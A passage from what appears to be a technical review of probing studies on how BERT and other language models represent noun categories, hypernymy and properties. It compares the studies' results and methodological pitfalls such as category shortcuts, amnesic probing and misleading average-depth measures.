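I(T; H₂₄) ≤ I(T; H₁₃) ≤ I(T; H₀)

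where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing the vectors reduces uncertainty about the label.

"Banana" has its own input embedding, so a perfect decoder could recognise the word at layer 0 and look up "fruit" in a list. For nouns whose category never changes, layer 0 therefore already contains all the category information. BERT-large's steep rise in accuracy on Morrow would then reflect how easily a linear classifier can extract the categories, not how much information the layers contain.

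However, the inequality applies to all the vectors of a sentence together. A single vector can gain information from the surrounding words, as happens with ambiguous and masked nouns.

The perfect decoder is also an unrealistic standard, because it already has the category of every word. A probe for fruits is trained on only a few examples and must then recognise other fruits. If this works at layer 9 but not at layer 0, the layers differ in a way that mutual information doesn't capture. A layer profile therefore measures how accessible a category is to one kind of probe with a certain amount of training data. If accuracy is higher at layer 9, it is reasonable to conclude that the category is more accessible there, but not that the layer contains more information about it.

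### Hypernymy with familiar and unfamiliar categories

The noun benchmarks test whether a probe can sort new nouns into classes it has seen examples of. Someone who knows a taxonomy also knows that a banana is a fruit and a fruit is a food, but that a fruit isn't a kind of banana. Researchers test this knowledge with hypernymy, the "is a kind of" relation between a specific word (the hyponym) and a more general one (the hypernym).

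Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, trained a neural network to decide whether one word was a hypernym of another, as "building" is of "skyscraper". Its input was the vectors of the two words, each taken from a Wikipedia sentence. The wrong pairs were difficult because the false hypernym came from the same broad group (animals, plants or objects) as the specific word. The specific words in the test had never appeared in training. The test had two versions, and the general words had appeared in training in only one of them. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, where guessing scores 50.

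| Vectors | Hypernyms seen in training | Hypernyms new |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, both words | 92.8 | 58.5 |
| Best of three older word-vector methods, both words | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| BERT, hypernym only | 48.4 | 47.5 |

In the easier condition, the hypernym was familiar from training and the specific word was new, but Cao and colleagues describe it the other way round. If "building" occurs in training, the probe can learn what the vectors of buildings have in common and recognise "skyscraper" as another one. This is the same task as sorting nouns into known classes, which a probe does very well using BERT's vectors. If "building" is new, the probe needs a general rule for telling hypernyms from other words, and it does little better than chance.

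Ravichander and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Omer Levy and others, which discusses how classifiers can rely on "prototypical hypernyms". Such a classifier learns that words like "animal" are often hypernyms and accepts them whatever the other word is. In the last row of the table, a probe that saw only the hypernym scored no better than chance, so this shortcut can't explain the 92.8%.

The probe may have done poorly on new hypernyms because it was trained on too few, so the result doesn't prove that BERT's vectors lack a general pattern. The pairs came from a set with only nine general categories, including bird, vehicle and tree, and the researchers used three-fold cross-validation, so the probe probably had about six hypernyms to learn from.

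A later study by Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) used far more pairs (230,215). According to Cao and colleagues, it found that models that predict masked words generally recognised hypernyms and reconstructed the hierarchy better than left-to-right models and older word vectors did. But the study trained its probes on direct and indirect pairs together. If the data contain robin–bird, bird–animal and robin–animal, a probe can learn that hypernymy carries over from one level to the next even if the model's vectors don't reflect this.

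### Stricter tests of taxonomy

Cao and colleagues removed this shortcut and several others. Their training and test sets shared no words, even in different grammatical forms. They excluded pairs from the same sentence and trained their probes only on direct pairs such as robin–bird. The probes classified each pair as one of six relations or as "unrelated". The table gives the scores for the last layer of two language models and for fastText, minus the score for random vectors. ModernBERT is a newer BERT-type model with 28 layers.

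| Test | fastText | ModernBERT | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising direct hypernyms (F1) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Correct in both word orders | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Recognising indirect hypernyms (F1) | −0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Recognising unrelated words (F1) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

ModernBERT's F1 for direct hypernyms was 0.42 before the subtraction, so a probe with random vectors reached about 0.19. Even the larger Llama model's score of 0.25 is far too low for a reliable taxonomy. Scores for indirect hypernyms fell as the number of steps between the words grew. The models' vectors all come from the last layer, which is seldom the best for noun categories, so another layer might do better.

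Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, probed every layer of three left-to-right models. They put word pairs into neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected", with no word appearing in both the training and test sets. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on hypernyms averaged 0.66 over all layers and reached 0.75 at the best one. In GPT-2, the figures were 0.52 and 0.56. The best layer was too uncertain for them to link any relation to specific layers.

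Diera and Scherp then reversed the order of the words in each pair, which turns hypernymy into hyponymy and vice versa. The table gives the accuracy before and after.

| Original relation | Order | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | Original | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Hypernymy | Reversed | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Hyponymy | Original | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Hyponymy | Reversed | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

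Accuracy drops by 0.07 to 0.09 for hypernymy and by 0.24 to 0.29 for hyponymy. Diera and Scherp conclude that the models don't represent the two directions equally well.

The probes do detect direction to some extent. A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer for both versions of a pair, so it would get the reversed version right only if it got the original wrong. Its accuracy on reversed hyponymy pairs would be at most 0.33 for Pythia, 0.26 for GPT-2 and 0.11 for Llama. The actual figures are well above these limits, especially for Llama. The comparison is rough because the best layer often differed between the two orders.

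This limits what the results for sorting nouns mean, but doesn't undermine them. A probe that recognises fruits at layer 9 doesn't show that BERT connects "fruit" with "food" at that layer, or at any other. The closest thing to a layer profile for taxonomy in a BERT-like model comes from the multilingual BERT study, which found a peak at layer 5. However, the two words in each pair came from the same sentence, which Cao and colleagues consider a possible shortcut.

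### Properties that follow from categories

A probe for "dangerous" may have learned to detect weapons instead. Suppose a test has 20 dangerous things, 15 of which are weapons, and no harmless weapons. A probe that detects only weapons would miss other dangerous things, such as tigers, but it would still have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75. Its F1 of 0.86 would be higher than every result for BERT on the property benchmarks.

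Pia Sommerauer and Antske Fokkens addressed this problem in their 2018 paper, *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*. As the title suggests, the solution is to test a classifier on both dangerous and harmless members of the same category, so that it can't tell them apart by recognising the category alone.

Gajbhiye and colleagues tested this problem differently, using the same nouns and properties as X-McRae. In the standard test, the nouns are new but the properties are familiar. One test question is whether people eat peaches in summer, and the training data include the answer for apples, bananas, oranges and pears. A model can answer correctly just from the similarity between peaches and these fruits. Gajbhiye and colleagues therefore added a test with new properties and another with both new nouns and new properties. They trained one copy of each model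 to represent nouns and another to represent properties, so these tests don't probe frozen vectors. The table gives the F1 in per cent.

| Method | New nouns | New properties | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 26.0 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| BERT-large | 75.3 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.7 | 26.9 | 9.4 |
| Nearest neighbour, skip-gram | 70.8 | 25.0 | 17.5 |

When only the nouns are new, the nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar training noun and copies its label. It has no information about the properties, yet it scores within five points of BERT-large and above the human expert, who scored 67. When only the properties are new, BERT-large loses more than half its score, and when both are new, it does no better than guessing.

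The failure isn't inevitable. When both were new, the smaller BERT-base scored 25.2, but it scored 46.0 when Gajbhiye and colleagues first trained it on 100,000 general statements such as "Bananas are an important food staple in the tropics". On CSLB, which has more training data, BERT-base scored 22.4 without this earlier training, while guessing scored 8.6.

Li and colleagues can't run the test with new properties, because they train a separate probe for each property. Their scores on X-McRae and CSLB could therefore largely reflect similarity between nouns. BERT's input embeddings do well on X-McRae but poorly on the everyday categories of Morrow. If the probes detected properties only through such categories, the X-McRae scores should be low too. This suggests that the probes don't rely on categories alone, though the comparison is imperfect because the two benchmarks choose their negatives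 differently.

The objection is weaker for category labels. People call a peach a fruit in large part because of the features it shares with apples, whereas its resemblance to apples isn't why it is eaten in summer. A probe that sorts nouns by such similarities is therefore doing at least part of what applying the label requires.

### Whether BERT uses the information

A probe may extract information that BERT doesn't use in its own predictions. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Ravichander and colleagues distinguish studies that treat a language model as a tool for obtaining knowledge from those that examine what the model itself can do. Someone who needs good word vectors for a database of foods doesn't have to know whether BERT uses them in the same way, but a claim about what BERT can do needs more evidence than a probe's accuracy.

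BERT's predictions are evidence that it has some access to categories. When Hanna and Mareček (2021) asked it for hypernyms directly in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, it gave the right one up to 57% of the time on words for which a correct answer was possible.

BERT's answers about a word's category depend heavily on how the question is worded. Ravichander and colleagues gave BERT sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and compared the probabilities it gave to nine categories. BERT always chose the right category on an existing set of 18 questions. On a larger set of 576, it was right 67.5% of the time, but only 44.1% when the questions were in the plural ("Robins are ___"). For "cars are", the most likely category was trees. BERT answered both versions correctly for 36.6% of the words, compared with 43.8% for word2vec, a much simpler method that picks the category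 whose vector is most similar to the word's.

BERT may often have been reproducing familiar phrases. It was right 78.3% of the time for pairs that occur in Wikipedia as "[hyponym] is a [hypernym]". So a probe can recognise birds from a layer's vectors even when the model doesn't use this information consistently in its predictions.

A more direct method is to remove the information and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) did this in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property and then removed the direction w that it used from every vector v:

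v′ = v − (w · v / ‖w‖²) w

In the earlier two-dimensional example, this turns both "banana" (10, 1) and "table" (10, −1) into (10, 0), so no classifier can tell them apart. Real vectors usually contain the property in several directions, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on the changed vectors and repeated the step until linear probes could no longer detect the property. They then compared BERT's word predictions before and after the removal. Removing any directions does some damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

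"Amnesic Probing" (Elazar et al., 2021) removed information about grammatical properties and types of named entity from BERT's representations and measured how much its word predictions worsened. A classifier's accuracy at detecting a property did not predict how much removing it hurt those predictions, so a property can be easy to detect but unimportant for predicting words.

The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so later blocks may still recover the property from a non-linear pattern or from other words in the sentence. It can also remove too much. Most fruits are edible and grow on plants, so removing "fruit" would also remove part of these properties, and a change in BERT's predictions might be due to any of them. The method also tests only one use of the information, predicting words.

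The choice of outcome is just as important. When Diera and Scherp removed small sets of features from the vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe went from correct to incorrect on 35% of the hypernym pairs and 41% of the hyponym pairs. In GPT-2, the figures were 4% and 14%. Diera and Scherp measured changes in the probe's answers and make no claim about the models' own predictions.

A suitable experiment for noun categories would be to mask "banana" in a sentence, remove the "fruit" directions from the mask's vector at one layer, and count how many of BERT's top predictions are still fruits. Repeating this at every layer would show where the category affects predictions, and this pattern could look quite different from that of probe accuracy across layers.

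### Why average depth misleads

Studies often reduce a layer profile to a single number, the average depth at which a property appears. Diera and Scherp weight each layer ℓ by its accuracy a_ℓ:

centre of mass = Σ_ℓ ℓ a_ℓ / Σ_ℓ a_ℓ

The centre of mass was close to the middle of the network for every relation in all three models. This is weak evidence of where the relations are, because the formula almost guarantees it. Accuracy never gets near zero, so even poor layers count almost as much as good ones. For example, if accuracy in a 32-layer model rises steadily from 0.57 at the bottom to 0.75 at the top, the best layer is the last one, but the centre of mass is only 52% of the way up.

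The same happens with the noun benchmarks. The formula gives a centre between layers 12.6 and 12.8 for Li and colleagues' BERT-large scores on all five benchmarks, while a completely flat profile would give 12.5. The profiles are quite different, from a plateau on X-McRae to a steep rise on Morrow, but the centre barely reflects these differences.

Tikhomirova and Wulff avoid part of the problem by first subtracting the worst layer's score. For BERT-large, this moves the centres to between 13.9 and 14.2, still almost the same for all five benchmarks. On four of them, the centre is in or next to the dip between the two peaks. An average of two peaks lies between them, even if the property is harder to detect there than on either side.

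Tenney and colleagues used a different average, which weights each layer by how much the score improves when the probe gets access to it. If half of the improvement comes at layer 2 and half at layer 22, the average is layer 12, where the score doesn't improve. This can easily happen when some examples are simple and others need a lot of context. The measure also requires scores that mostly rise from layer to layer. BERT-large's single-layer scores on X-McRae are 69.1 at layer 0 and 69.4 at layer 24, with ups and downs in between. For these scores, the measure would give an average depth of layer −51.

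Niu and colleagues re-examined the pipeline picture and doubt that depth alone is the right way to describe BERT. Their probe also accounts for a word's position in the sentence and for variation between training runs. For noun categories, even reporting the score at every layer with its uncertainty would help, since differences of about two points between layers in Li and colleagues' scores could be due to chance.

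Even a sharp, reliable peak in a probe's accuracy wouldn't show where the model stores its knowledge of a category. BERT stores what it has learned in its weights, and uses them to compute a new vector for "banana" in each sentence. If a category is easiest to detect at layer 9, the weights responsible could be anywhere from the input embeddings to the ninth block. The peak shows only that the layers above 9 aren't needed to produce vectors from which a probe can recognise the category that well.
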